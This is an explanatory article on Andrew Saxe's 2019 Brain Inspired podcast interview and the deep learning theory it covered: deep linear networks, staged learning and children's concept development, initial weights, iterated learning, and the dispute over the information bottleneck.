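# Andrew Saxe's 2019 Brain Inspired interview on deep learning theory

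## The interview and the ideas needed to follow it

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. Engineers build a network of simple computing units in several layers, and a training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network does its task. No one can fully explain why this works so well, and deep learning theory is the attempt to explain it mathematically. On 6 November 2019, the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks devoted episode 52 of his podcast Brain Inspired to the subject, with Andrew Saxe, then at the University of Oxford, as his guest. The interview runs for 1 hour, 25 minutes and 48 seconds.

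According to Middlebrooks's summary on the episode's page, Brain Inspired's *BI 052 Andrew Saxe* (2019), he and Saxe discussed what Saxe had learned from studying linear deep networks, and how depth and initial weights affect learning. They also discussed when replay (training again on stored experiences) is appropriate, how semantics develop, and what all of this might reveal about learning in brains. "Semantics" here means knowledge of things and their properties, such as a child's knowledge that canaries fly.

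The show notes list three papers that "we discuss or mention". *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) tests whether training finds the compact solutions that deep networks can in principle represent. *A theory of memory replay and generalization performance in neural networks* is about replay. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), is about how concepts develop. Middlebrooks also recommends a talk, *High-Dimensional Dynamics of Generalization Errors*. Saxe had given a talk in Cambridge in February 2019 with almost the same title, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Saxe, 2019), and its abstract covers topics from deep linear networks to replay during sleep.

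The show notes don't list the paper in which Saxe and several co-authors disputed the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which holds, roughly, that networks learn well by discarding what they don't need from their input. The paper may have come up anyway, since show notes are not a full index. The notes also list nothing on AI risk or governance, but that doesn't show what Saxe thought about either. His lab did move towards the subject later. Lin's notice *Research Fellow*, with a closing date of 26 March 2026, invited applications for a post there on deep learning theory and AI safety.

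Saxe's training partly explains the mix of subjects. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Andrew Saxe*, he took his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, advised by Jay McClelland, Surya Ganguli, Andrew Ng and Christoph Schreiner. McClelland, a psychologist, and Ganguli, who worked in applied physics, both co-wrote the papers on deep linear networks. Saxe then held a postdoctoral fellowship with Haim Sompolinsky at Harvard before moving to Oxford. University College London's Gatsby Unit and Sainsbury Wellcome Centre announced his move there in June 2021 (*Andrew Saxe joins GCNU and SWC as Joint Group Leader*), and he is now a professor at both.

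The 2019 page has a recording and a short description but no transcript. Saxe's papers are the best sources for the ideas themselves. He also discussed them when he returned to the show on 21 November 2021 with James Fitzgerald and Weinan Sun. The page for that episode, Brain Inspired's *BI 120 James Fitzgerald, Andrew Saxe, Weinan Sun* (2021), has a full transcript. Remarks made two years later can't substitute for what Saxe said in 2019, but Middlebrooks did recall the first conversation, telling him that "we talked all about your deep linear networks last time you were on."

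### Weights, layers and gradient descent

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. A researcher can inspect all four and record every number in the network at every moment of training, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They argue that theory is hard because of how many numbers there are and how they interact.

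In the example that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli use, a network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as "can move" and "can fly". In the simplest coding, each item has its own input unit, so "canary" means that the canary unit is at 1 and the others are at 0. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A layer of units between input and output is a hidden layer. The weights leading from one layer to the next form a table, or matrix, and a network's depth is usually the number of these matrices. A shallow network here has only one, which connects items directly to properties.

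Training by gradient descent starts from initial weights, usually small random numbers, and repeats the same step many times. Each step compares the network's output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly, in the direction that most reduces the squared error. In the simplest case, the network has one weight $w$ and outputs $wx$, and the right answer is 1 when the input $x$ is 1. If $w$ starts at 0.01, the output falls short by 0.99. Gradient descent adds that shortfall, times a small learning rate, to the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 0.109. The next shortfall is 0.891, so the next step is a little smaller, and the steps keep shrinking as $w$ approaches 1.

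Full-batch gradient descent computes the error over all the examples before each update to the network. Stochastic gradient descent updates the network after one example or a small random group of them. When the steps are tiny, the two methods give nearly the same result on average. Theorists usually treat training as smooth motion in time, so that they can write it as a differential equation and sometimes solve it.

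### Generalization, overtraining and a teacher with known answers

The goal is usually for a network to do well on new examples, not just to reach a low error on the training examples. How well it does on new examples is called its generalization. In 2021, Saxe illustrated this with a network that learns to tell dogs from cats and is then tested on new pictures of dogs and cats.

A network's training error can keep falling while its error on new examples rises. A network trained repeatedly on the same limited set of examples first learns the pattern they share and later learns their accidental features as well. Sun gave an everyday example in the same episode: a man loses $10,000 on number 27 at a casino and concludes that 27 will always be a bad number. Overtraining means training past the point at which error on new examples starts to rise, and early stopping means stopping before that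 point. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) distinguish overtraining, which comes from training for too long, from overfitting, by which they mean the harm done by a model that is too large for its data.

They also show that overtraining depends on reusing data. When the network sees each example only once, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the direction that lowers the true error, so overtraining can't happen. Stochastic gradient descent alone doesn't prevent overtraining, because in practice it makes many passes through one fixed dataset.

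With photographs, researchers can only estimate a network's true error, because nobody knows the true rule that separates dogs from cats. The teacher-student setting avoids this problem. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights that the researcher draws at random. It turns random inputs into outputs, and the researcher adds noise to these. A second network, the student, trains on the resulting examples. Since the researcher knows the teacher's weights, they can calculate the student's error on all possible new examples.

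For a student with a single layer of weights, Advani and Saxe solve the whole course of training. The inputs vary more along some directions than along others. Write $\lambda$ for how strongly the training inputs vary along one direction, $\sigma_w^2$ for the typical squared size of the teacher's weights, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ for the variance of the noise. If the student starts with all its weights at zero, that direction contributes to its error after training time $t$ the amount

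$$\sigma_w^2\, e^{-2\lambda t/\tau} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t/\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of training. The first term is the part of the rule the student has yet to learn, and it falls to zero. The second is noise that the student has taken for part of the rule, and it grows.

For example, let the signal variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.2. Along a direction where the inputs vary well ($\lambda = 1$), the error starts at 1, falls to about 0.17 and then rises to 0.2, so training too long does little harm. Along a direction where they barely vary ($\lambda = 0.1$), the error starts at 1, falls to 0.67 and then rises to 2, so a student that trains to the end does worse there than one that never trained. These weak directions are also the slowest to learn. Early stopping works because it ends training after the student has learned the strong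 directions and before it has absorbed much noise from the weak ones.

The noise in the teacher can represent the student's limitations as well as real randomness. Saxe pointed out in 2021 that a perfectly regular world looks noisy to a student that is too simple to represent it, or that receives only 50 of the 100 inputs the teacher uses. This makes the setting less artificial than it first appears, though a randomly drawn teacher is still a poor model of anything as structured as a world of dogs and cats. Advani and Saxe found the same qualitative behaviour in simulations with more complex networks and with images of handwritten digits.

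### Deep linear networks

The units described so far only add up their weighted inputs. In practical networks, each unit then applies an activation function, a fixed rule that turns the sum into the unit's output. Two common ones are tanh, which converts any number to one between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Given sums of −2, 0.5 and 3, tanh units output about −0.96, 0.46 and 1.00, while ReLU units output 0, 0.5 and 3. A linear unit outputs the sum unchanged.

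Dropping the activation function limits what a network can learn. A linear network's output for two inputs together is always the sum of its outputs for each alone. If it outputs 1 when only the first input is on, and 1 when only the second is on, it must output 2 when both are on. It therefore can't learn "exactly one of the two", which requires an output of 0 when both are on.

A deep linear network has two or more layers of weights and no activation functions. With two layers,

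$$\text{output} = W_2 W_1 x$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ the table of weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the table out of it. Two tables multiplied together make one table, so a shallow network with weights $W_s = W_2 W_1$ gives exactly the same outputs. This holds for any number of layers. Depth adds nothing to what the network can compute.

Adding a hidden layer can even limit what a linear network can compute. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), a deep linear network can match a shallow one if, and only if, its hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of its input and output. For example, a toy dataset from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli has four items (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and five properties. Both animals can move, and each of the four items has one property to itself. A shallow network for this dataset needs 20 weights. A deep one with four hidden units has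 36 and can compute exactly the same mapping. With three hidden units, it can't fit the data exactly, however long it trains.

The sixteen extra weights don't change what the network can compute, but they do change how it learns. A smaller example shows this. If we split the weight of the one-weight network in two, the output becomes $w_2 w_1 x$. With both weights at 0.1, the output starts at 0.01, as before. Gradient descent now multiplies the change in each weight by the other weight, because a change in $w_1$ reaches the output only through $w_2$. In the first step, each weight moves from 0.1 to 0.1099, and the output rises from 0.01 to about 0.012, whereas the single weight rose to 0.109. Much later, with both weights at 0.7 and the output at 0.49, one step adds about 0.051, some 25 times as much as the first step, although the remaining error has roughly halved. The deep network therefore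 starts slowly and speeds up, while the shallow one takes its largest step first.

The error surface also changes shape. In the shallow case it is a bowl with one lowest point. In the deep case the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the right answer, but (0, 0), halfway between them, gives a wrong one, so the surface is non-convex. Training can't start from (0, 0), because each weight's step is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero, and it is slow at first from nearby. This is why initial weights matter so much in a deep network. Still, Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey the proofs that, for squared error, the surface has no false minima where training could get stuck for good, only true minima and saddle points, which are flat places with a way down.

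In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied such networks because of this mismatch. Practical networks have both depth and nonlinear units, and it is hard to tell which causes what. A deep linear network has only depth, so any difference between how it learns and how the shallow network learns must come from depth. The equations are also simple enough to solve by hand in useful cases. Saxe explained this preference for simple models in 2021, when Middlebrooks asked why he and his co-authors were again using linear networks, this time shallow ones. He said his impulse is "to go as simple as you possibly can" and still capture what is essential, and that he hoped one day to have nonlinear versions.

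Theorists still use deep linear networks. Simon and colleagues list them first among their examples of solvable settings, whose role they compare to that of the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of ReLU networks, builds its own theory on them. Algebra alone doesn't show how far their behaviour carries over to a network with activation functions. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that a linear network would perform poorly on complex real-world problems. They also trained a tanh network and a linear one on the same task, and their formulas approximated both learning curves reasonably well. They warned that the match was likely to depend on the problem.

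## How deep linear networks learn in stages, and how concepts develop

The two-weight network described above learns slowly at first and then speeds up. A larger deep linear network learns each pattern in its data this way, starting with the strongest. Saxe and colleagues derived this in 2013 and later used it to explain how children's concepts develop.

### From small weights to an S-shaped curve

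Two matrices summarise the data. $\Sigma^{x}$ records how the inputs vary together, and $\Sigma^{yx}$ records how strongly each output goes with each input. With very small steps, gradient descent on a network with output $W_2 W_1 x$ becomes

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma^{x}\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma^{x}\right) W_1^T$$

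where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate and $T$ marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The bracket is what the network still has to learn. As in the two-weight network, each layer changes at a rate equal to this remainder times the other layer's weights.

These equations are hard to solve because every weight affects every other. Saxe and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, which makes $\Sigma^{x}$ the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). This is exactly true when each item has its own input unit and the matrices add up one example of each item. They then apply the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

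$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$$

Each term is a mode. The vector $v_\alpha$ assigns a number to every item, $u_\alpha$ assigns a number to every property, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strongly the two patterns are associated. For example, $v_\alpha$ might contrast animals with plants, while $u_\alpha$ contrasts moving with having roots.

Weights that serve the same mode in both layers reinforce each other, while weights that serve different modes compete. If each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, the competition disappears, and each mode behaves like a separate two-weight network whose target is $s$. When its two weights are equal, their product $a$, which is the strength of the mode in the network, follows

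$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

Growth is slow when $a$ is near zero, fastest when $a$ is half of $s$, and slow again near the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength. If $a_0$ is a small number $\epsilon$, the mode comes within $\epsilon$ of its final strength after about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

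A mode twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long to learn. Smaller starting weights delay the rise but barely change the rise itself, so the transition looks more abrupt.

Random initial weights don't give each mode its own direction, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the formula is still a good approximation if the weights are small. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) attributes this to the network's singular vectors lining up with those of the data before the singular values grow one by one. Between these bursts of growth, the network is near a saddle point and the error hardly changes.

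A shallow network with no initial knowledge follows a different curve, $s(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$. The singular value $s$ sets each mode's final strength, but every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, about $0.69\tau$.

### An example with four items

The figures in this example are new calculations from the formulas, not results from the papers. The example adds two properties to the earlier dataset of canary, salmon, oak and rose: all four items grow, and the two plants have roots. As before, the two animals move, and each item has one property of its own. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with this structure as the standard illustration.

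Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with its closest relative and one with each of the other two items. Adding these overlaps, with a minus sign wherever a mode puts two items on opposite sides, gives the square of each singular value: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for the mode that treats all items alike, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animals against plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for each pair of relatives. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the learning times are:

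| Mode | Singular value | Learned by |
|---|---|---|
| All four items together | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.0τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.3τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ |

With only the first mode, the network would give every item the average properties: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving and 0.25 for swimming. Adding the second mode raises "a canary can move" to 1. It also raises "a canary can swim" to 0.5, because one of the two animals swims, and this error remains until the third mode is added.

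The modes overlap in time, so the error never reaches 0.5. The prediction that a canary can swim peaks at about 0.38 near $2.6\tau$, when the animal-plant mode has reached 82% of its strength and the canary-salmon mode only 15%. By $5\tau$ the prediction has fallen to about 0.02. The network makes this mistake even though no training example shows a canary swimming. In a shallow network that starts from zero, the three contributions grow in proportion to one another and cancel throughout training, so the prediction stays at 0.

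### What the theory explains about children

Developmental psychologists have reported that children usually learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and that long periods of little change can end in abrupt reorganisation. They have also found that children sometimes hold false beliefs they can't have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones. In their work on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues argue that all three findings follow from the equations above.

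To go beyond toy examples, Saxe and his colleagues generated data from an evolutionary tree. Each property passes down the tree with a small chance of mutating on each branch, so closely related items end up with similar properties. They calculated the singular values and found that broader distinctions always have larger ones. A deep linear network that starts with small weights must therefore separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. The S-shaped learning curve makes these transitions abrupt, and false beliefs, such as the belief that canaries can swim, arise in the intervals between them.

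Earlier critics of simple associationist accounts, in which children gradually accumulate links between things and their properties, argued that such learning should improve steadily and not produce new false beliefs. The deep linear network is a counterexample because it learns gradually by reducing its total error over all items and properties, and the fastest way to do that sometimes makes an individual prediction worse. Gradual learning can therefore produce false beliefs, but this doesn't show that children's false beliefs arise in this way.

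The theory also covers how children extend new facts. Suppose someone teaches the network that an oak has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. The network then extends the property to other items according to how similar their hidden representations are to the oak's. In the four-item example, a network that has learned only the first mode extends the property fully to every item. After two modes, it extends the property fully to the rose but only at strength 0.21 to the canary. After all four, the strengths are 0.37 for the rose and 0.14 for the canary. Children's generalizations also tend to narrow with age.

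Saxe and colleagues use the modes to define how typical an item is of its category. A sparrow, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. An item's typicality for a distinction is its entry in the vector $v_\alpha$ for that mode. On a bird-fish mode, the most typical birds lie at one extreme and the most typical fish at the other. Each entry equals a weighted sum of the item's properties. The data determine the weights, whereas researchers often chose them by hand in earlier theories. The network responds more strongly to typical items, which fits the finding that people classify them faster.

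Category coherence is about why "dogs" seems a more natural category than "blue things". Suppose that a category contains $K_o$ of the world's $N_o$ items and has $K_f$ characteristic properties out of $N_f$. Each characteristic property appears in a member with probability $p$, and background properties appear with a lower probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define coherence as

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

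If $C$ is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. This threshold is fairly low. For example, in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26 if each property appears in 40% of members and 10% of other cases, so the network can learn it. Earlier definitions were circular because they needed the members to identify the relevant properties and the properties to identify the members. The network avoids this problem by learning both together.

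For categories in a hierarchy, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as the singular value. This creates a difficulty, because people name things most readily at a middle level ("bird", not "animal" or "robin"), and in experiments with artificial categories they often learn that level first. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies usually involve older children. They also show that the middle level can have the largest singular value if its categories are sufficiently unlike one another. This makes the theory harder to test, because it is now compatible with either order. A convincing test would require measuring the similarities between items first and then predicting the order of learning.

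### How well the assumptions hold

The theory matches child development only qualitatively. It gives an order of events and the shape of a curve, but no way to convert $\tau$ into months of childhood. Saxe and colleagues also say that the phenomena a linear model can capture "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition", and list context, causal reasoning and understanding other minds among the things it leaves out.

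The data are also far tidier than a child's experience. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* addresses part of this worry. It describes three kinds of neural network trained on more than 5 million words of speech addressed to children. All three learned complex semantic relationships among 720 test words. Networks can therefore learn useful structure without clean artificial data, although this result isn't evidence about the order in which they learn it.

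The assumption that inputs are uncorrelated affects how learning begins. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) added a bias term to a deep linear network, which amounts to an extra input that is always on. The network then began by giving the average answer for every input. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits did this even without bias terms, because the images resemble one another. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the correlations by moving each kind of digit to its own part of a larger image.

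Rubruck and colleagues also trained people for three days to match pictures of planets with sets of plants arranged in a hierarchy. Early on, people too often chose the plants at the top level of the hierarchy, as a learner giving average answers would. Linear networks without bias terms didn't make this error, but networks with them did. This supports the general approach, since a small change to the model reproduced the human pattern. The error faded faster in shallow networks than in deep ones, which made the shallow networks look more like people in this respect, but Rubruck and colleagues caution that the time scales are hard to compare.

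Children also have some knowledge built in or learned very early. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) report categories in a visual part of the brain long before children can talk. This makes small random weights a doubtful description of the infant brain as a whole, but it doesn't contradict a theory about learning the properties of things, because such a theory can take perception as given.

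The order in which a network learns modes also depends on the learning rule. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that stochastic gradient descent still learns five modes in order of strength in a network with six layers of weights, though more slowly. Muon, a newer training method used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, rescales each weight update to make its singular values about equal. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon* and found that all modes grow at the same speed, so the weakest finish first.

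They then tested whether losing the strongest-first order does any harm. Their network had seven sources of input and seven kinds of output, joined by a shared hidden layer, and the same simple rule linked every input source to every output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Stochastic gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training pairings perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent gave correct answers for the other 35. Learning in stages can therefore help generalization. Because the order of learning depends on the learning rule, the order in which children learn is evidence about the brain's learning rule as well as about the world they learn from.

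### What the initial weights change

Small initial weights produce clear stages, but they can make a very deep network extremely slow to train. In his 2025 lecture slides, *Models of representation learning dynamics*, Saxe estimates that the delay relative to a shallow network grows exponentially with depth. If each layer starts with a strength of 0.1, each additional layer multiplies the delay by about ten.

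Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that making the weights larger isn't enough. A common method at the time drew each weight at random from a bell curve, scaled so that signals kept their length on average through each layer. Multiplying many matrices of such weights together shrinks most directions almost to nothing and greatly stretches a few others, so the error signals that the early layers need largely vanish. A random orthogonal matrix, by contrast, only rotates or reflects its input, and so does a product of any number of them. In linear networks of up to 100 layers trained on handwritten digits, training time grew with depth for the bell-curve weights but stayed flat for the orthogonal ones. The difference was modest at about six layers, the usual depth of large applications then.

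The balance between the layers' initial weights matters as well as their overall size. Suppose that in a two-weight network $w_2$ starts at 10 and $w_1$ near zero. Nearly all the change during learning is then in $w_1$. The deep network learns like a shallow one, with its output approaching the target at a rate set by $w_2^2 = 100$, whatever the singular value.

Theorists call this "lazy" learning because the internal representations hardly change, and call the staged kind "rich". Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the equations exactly for the whole range between the two. Their solution depends on the gap $W_2^T W_2 - W_1 W_1^T$, which training leaves unchanged and which they assume is the same in every hidden direction. When the gap is zero, the modes follow the S-shaped curves. As it becomes more positive or more negative, the curves turn into the shallow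 network's exponential ones. The solution still requires uncorrelated inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

Which layer starts with larger weights affects generalization. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things and then taught them a new property of one item. Networks with balanced layers extended the property to related items. So did networks that started with much larger output weights, because their small input weights had still learned the hierarchy. Networks that started with much larger input weights didn't extend the property to related items.

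Objects that evoke similar brain activity in one person tend to do so in other people, and even in monkeys, although individual neurons differ. Saxe and colleagues found the same in networks that start with small weights. Two such networks learn different hidden units but nearly identical patterns of similarity between objects. Networks that start with large weights can differ in both. Saxe and colleagues speculate that brains also find solutions with nearly the smallest possible weights.

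### Efficient solutions that training doesn't find

A common explanation for deep networks' success is that depth allows compact solutions. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, by Maxwell Nye and Saxe, tests whether training finds these solutions. They chose two functions with known compact solutions, wrote those solutions into the weights by hand, added random noise and trained the networks from there. The amount of noise that training can undo shows how close to the compact solution a network has to start in order to find it.

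The first function was parity, whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A deep network can compute it by combining neighbouring bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes a number of units proportional to the number of bits, while a shallow network may need exponentially many. For strings of 16 to 128 bits, the networks recovered the solution only when the noise was small. They failed when they started from typical random weights, even when Nye and Saxe allowed only the connections that the correct solution uses.

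The other function was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. It is linear, so a deep linear network can represent it. Computing a 1,024-point transform directly takes about a million connections, while the fast Fourier transform takes about 20,000, spread over ten layers. Nye and Saxe trained on the exact error over all possible inputs, so a lack of data couldn't explain a failure. They also penalised large weights to encourage sparse solutions. Networks that started far from the fast Fourier transform never found it.

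The theory of modes helps to explain this. It describes how the overall mapping from input to output develops, but many sets of weights produce the same mapping. The equations do not favour the set with the fewest connections. The singular values of the Fourier transform are also all equal, so they do not determine an order in which to build the solution.

Later work narrows the result. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that standard networks learn parity when the answer depends on only a few of the bits, though the number of training steps rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) built the general divide-and-conquer pattern of fast transforms into their model and left the details to training. The model recovered the fast Fourier transform for up to 1,024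 points. Nye and Saxe had suggested that deep learning might depend on architectures that impose the right structure, which seems to be correct for the Fourier transform.

### Language passed between generations

Staged learning can also change the data when one learner teaches the next. Iterated learning is a theory that languages become more regular because each generation learns from the previous one's speech, and the parts that are hard to learn tend to disappear. Jarvis and colleagues modelled this with linear networks, treating a language as a mapping from meanings to signals. Each network trains for a limited time, and its outputs become the training targets for the next.

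In the four-item example, if every generation stops training at $4.3\tau$, the first deep network learns the animal-plant mode almost completely but brings the canary-salmon mode only to 0.84. The next generation has a weaker target, so it learns the canary-salmon mode more slowly and reaches 0.53. The two after that reach 0.08 and 0.002. By then, the animal-plant mode has lost less than 1% of its strength. In a shallow network, every mode loses the same 1.4% per generation, so the whole language weakens evenly and no structure stands out.

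Losing modes makes a language simpler but can also make it less useful. After four generations, for example, the deep network describes the canary and the salmon in practically the same way. Jarvis and colleagues avoid this with data in which some parts of a signal describe features such as colour and shape, while others are arbitrary names for individual objects. They prove that the mode connecting the descriptive parts is always the strongest, so a deep network can drop the arbitrary modes and still give every object that differs in the described features its own signal. They also prove that stopping a single generation early can't guarantee this result, and that for a starting strength of 0.001 the process works best at about 15 layers.

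The model simplifies language heavily. Signals are continuous numbers, not words, and every learner sees every meaning. No generation can invent a new signal, so the regular structure has to be present from the start, and iterated learning only removes what obscures it. Iterated learning also can't stop a network from relying on arbitrary features of the input, and this reliance limits how well the network handles new objects. Jarvis and colleagues found that the reliance shrinks as the number of objects to describe grows.

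## The dispute over the information bottleneck

According to the information bottleneck theory, a single network benefits from losing some of the information in its input late in training. This is similar to the iterated-learning model, in which a language becomes more regular because each generation loses part of it. Saxe and six co-authors tested the bottleneck theory and rejected its main claims, and its originators replied publicly.

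### Measuring what a layer keeps

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable takes its $i$-th value with probability $p_i$, its entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely patterns has 12. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T|X)$$

where $H(T|X)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $T$ once we know $X$.

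Suppose the input $X$ is a string of 12 binary digits, $Y$ is a yes-or-no label, and $T$ is the activity of a hidden layer. A layer that responds differently to each of the 4,096 strings carries 12 bits about the input. The label carries at most 1 bit, so at least 11 of the 12 are useless for the task.

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a principle for finding the useful part. The best representation $T$ is the one that minimises

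$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. A low $\beta$ favours throwing almost everything away, and a high one favours keeping everything that helps to predict the label.

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied this to deep networks. Each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so later layers can't recover information about the label that an earlier one loses. They placed each layer on a graph called the information plane, with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical. As the network trains, each layer traces a path across this plane.

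### The theory at its strongest

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted such paths in 2017 for a small tanh network. The theory that came out of this work makes three claims:

1. Training has a fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about both input and label, and then a compression phase, in which they lose information about the input.
2. Compression causes good generalization.
3. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression.

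The argument linking compression to generalization rests on a bound in Tishby and Zaslavsky's paper. A layer with $K$ possible states, trained on $n$ examples, can appear to carry more information about the label than it does. The bound on this excess is roughly proportional to $K/\sqrt{n}$. $K$ is about $2^{I(X;T)}$, where $I(X;T)$ is the layer's information about the input, so losing one bit of that information halves the bound, as would quadrupling the data. Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." However, the bound describes the worst case, so although it shows that a compressed representation is safe, an uncompressed one may still generalize well.

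The argument about randomness concerns training after the error has become small. Before then, the gradients from different examples mostly point in similar directions. Afterwards, the average gradient is smaller than the variation between examples, so the weights move randomly among settings that keep the error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this movement makes the weights as random as the low error allows. They thought such weights would also leave as much uncertainty as possible about the input, and so carry as little information about it as possible.

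In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue that none of the three claims holds in general. If all three were true, one quantity would explain why deep learning works and would let researchers compare any two architectures in bits. The researchers first presented the work at a conference in 2018, and the journal version appeared six weeks after Saxe's interview.

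### Compression depends on the activation function

Saxe and colleagues first repeated the 2017 experiment with its original code. The network has layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and sorts the 4,096 input strings into two classes. To calculate information, they divided each tanh unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin its activity fell into. Both phases appeared, as in the original.

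They then replaced tanh with ReLU. A ReLU unit's activity has no upper limit, so they divided the range between the lowest and highest activity during training into 100 equal bins. Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and it used sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends as tanh does.

The same difference appeared in a larger network trained on images of handwritten digits, although that result comes from a single training run. The difference also appeared with two other methods of estimating information. Softsign, which flattens at both ends more gently than tanh, produced milder compression, while softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced no compression.

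To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues studied a chain of three neurons. The input $x$ comes from a standard bell curve, and the hidden unit's activity is $h = \tanh(wx)$. The input completely determines the bin, so $H(T|X)$ is zero and the information is simply the entropy of the bins. The probability of each bin follows from converting its edges back into input values and finding the area under the bell curve between them. With 30 bins, this calculation gives:

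| Weight $w$ | Where the activity falls | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | In the two bins on either side of zero | 1 bit |
| 1 | Almost evenly across all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% in the two end bins | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% in the two end bins | 1.15 bits |

Thirty bins can hold at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits, so at a weight of 1 the unit is close to the maximum. At a weight of 100 it holds little more than one bit, which records whether the input was positive or negative.

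Training usually moves a tanh network down this table. Its weights start small and must grow because tanh is almost linear near zero, and units that stay there can compute only linear functions. As the weights grow, information rises and then falls. With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always falls in the bin at zero, while the positive half spreads over more bins as the weights grow. If the bins have a fixed width, each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit.

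### Why the bins matter

Without bins, the hidden unit's information about a continuous input is infinite. Tanh never gives two inputs the same output, so the exact value of $h$ determines $x$ to any number of decimal places. For a finite dataset, the information is finite, and it stays at 12 bits for the 4,096 strings as long as no two of them produce exactly the same activity. Training cannot reduce the information in either case.

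A layer in the "compression phase" therefore still contains information about the input, but the differences between inputs have become smaller than a bin. The network doesn't use bins, so later layers can in principle still use those differences.

Whether compression appears can depend on the choice of bins. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower towards −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. They also tried the computer's full numerical precision, or about $2^{32}$ bins per unit. Most layers then kept 12 bits of information, and only the last and smallest ones lost any, near the end of training.

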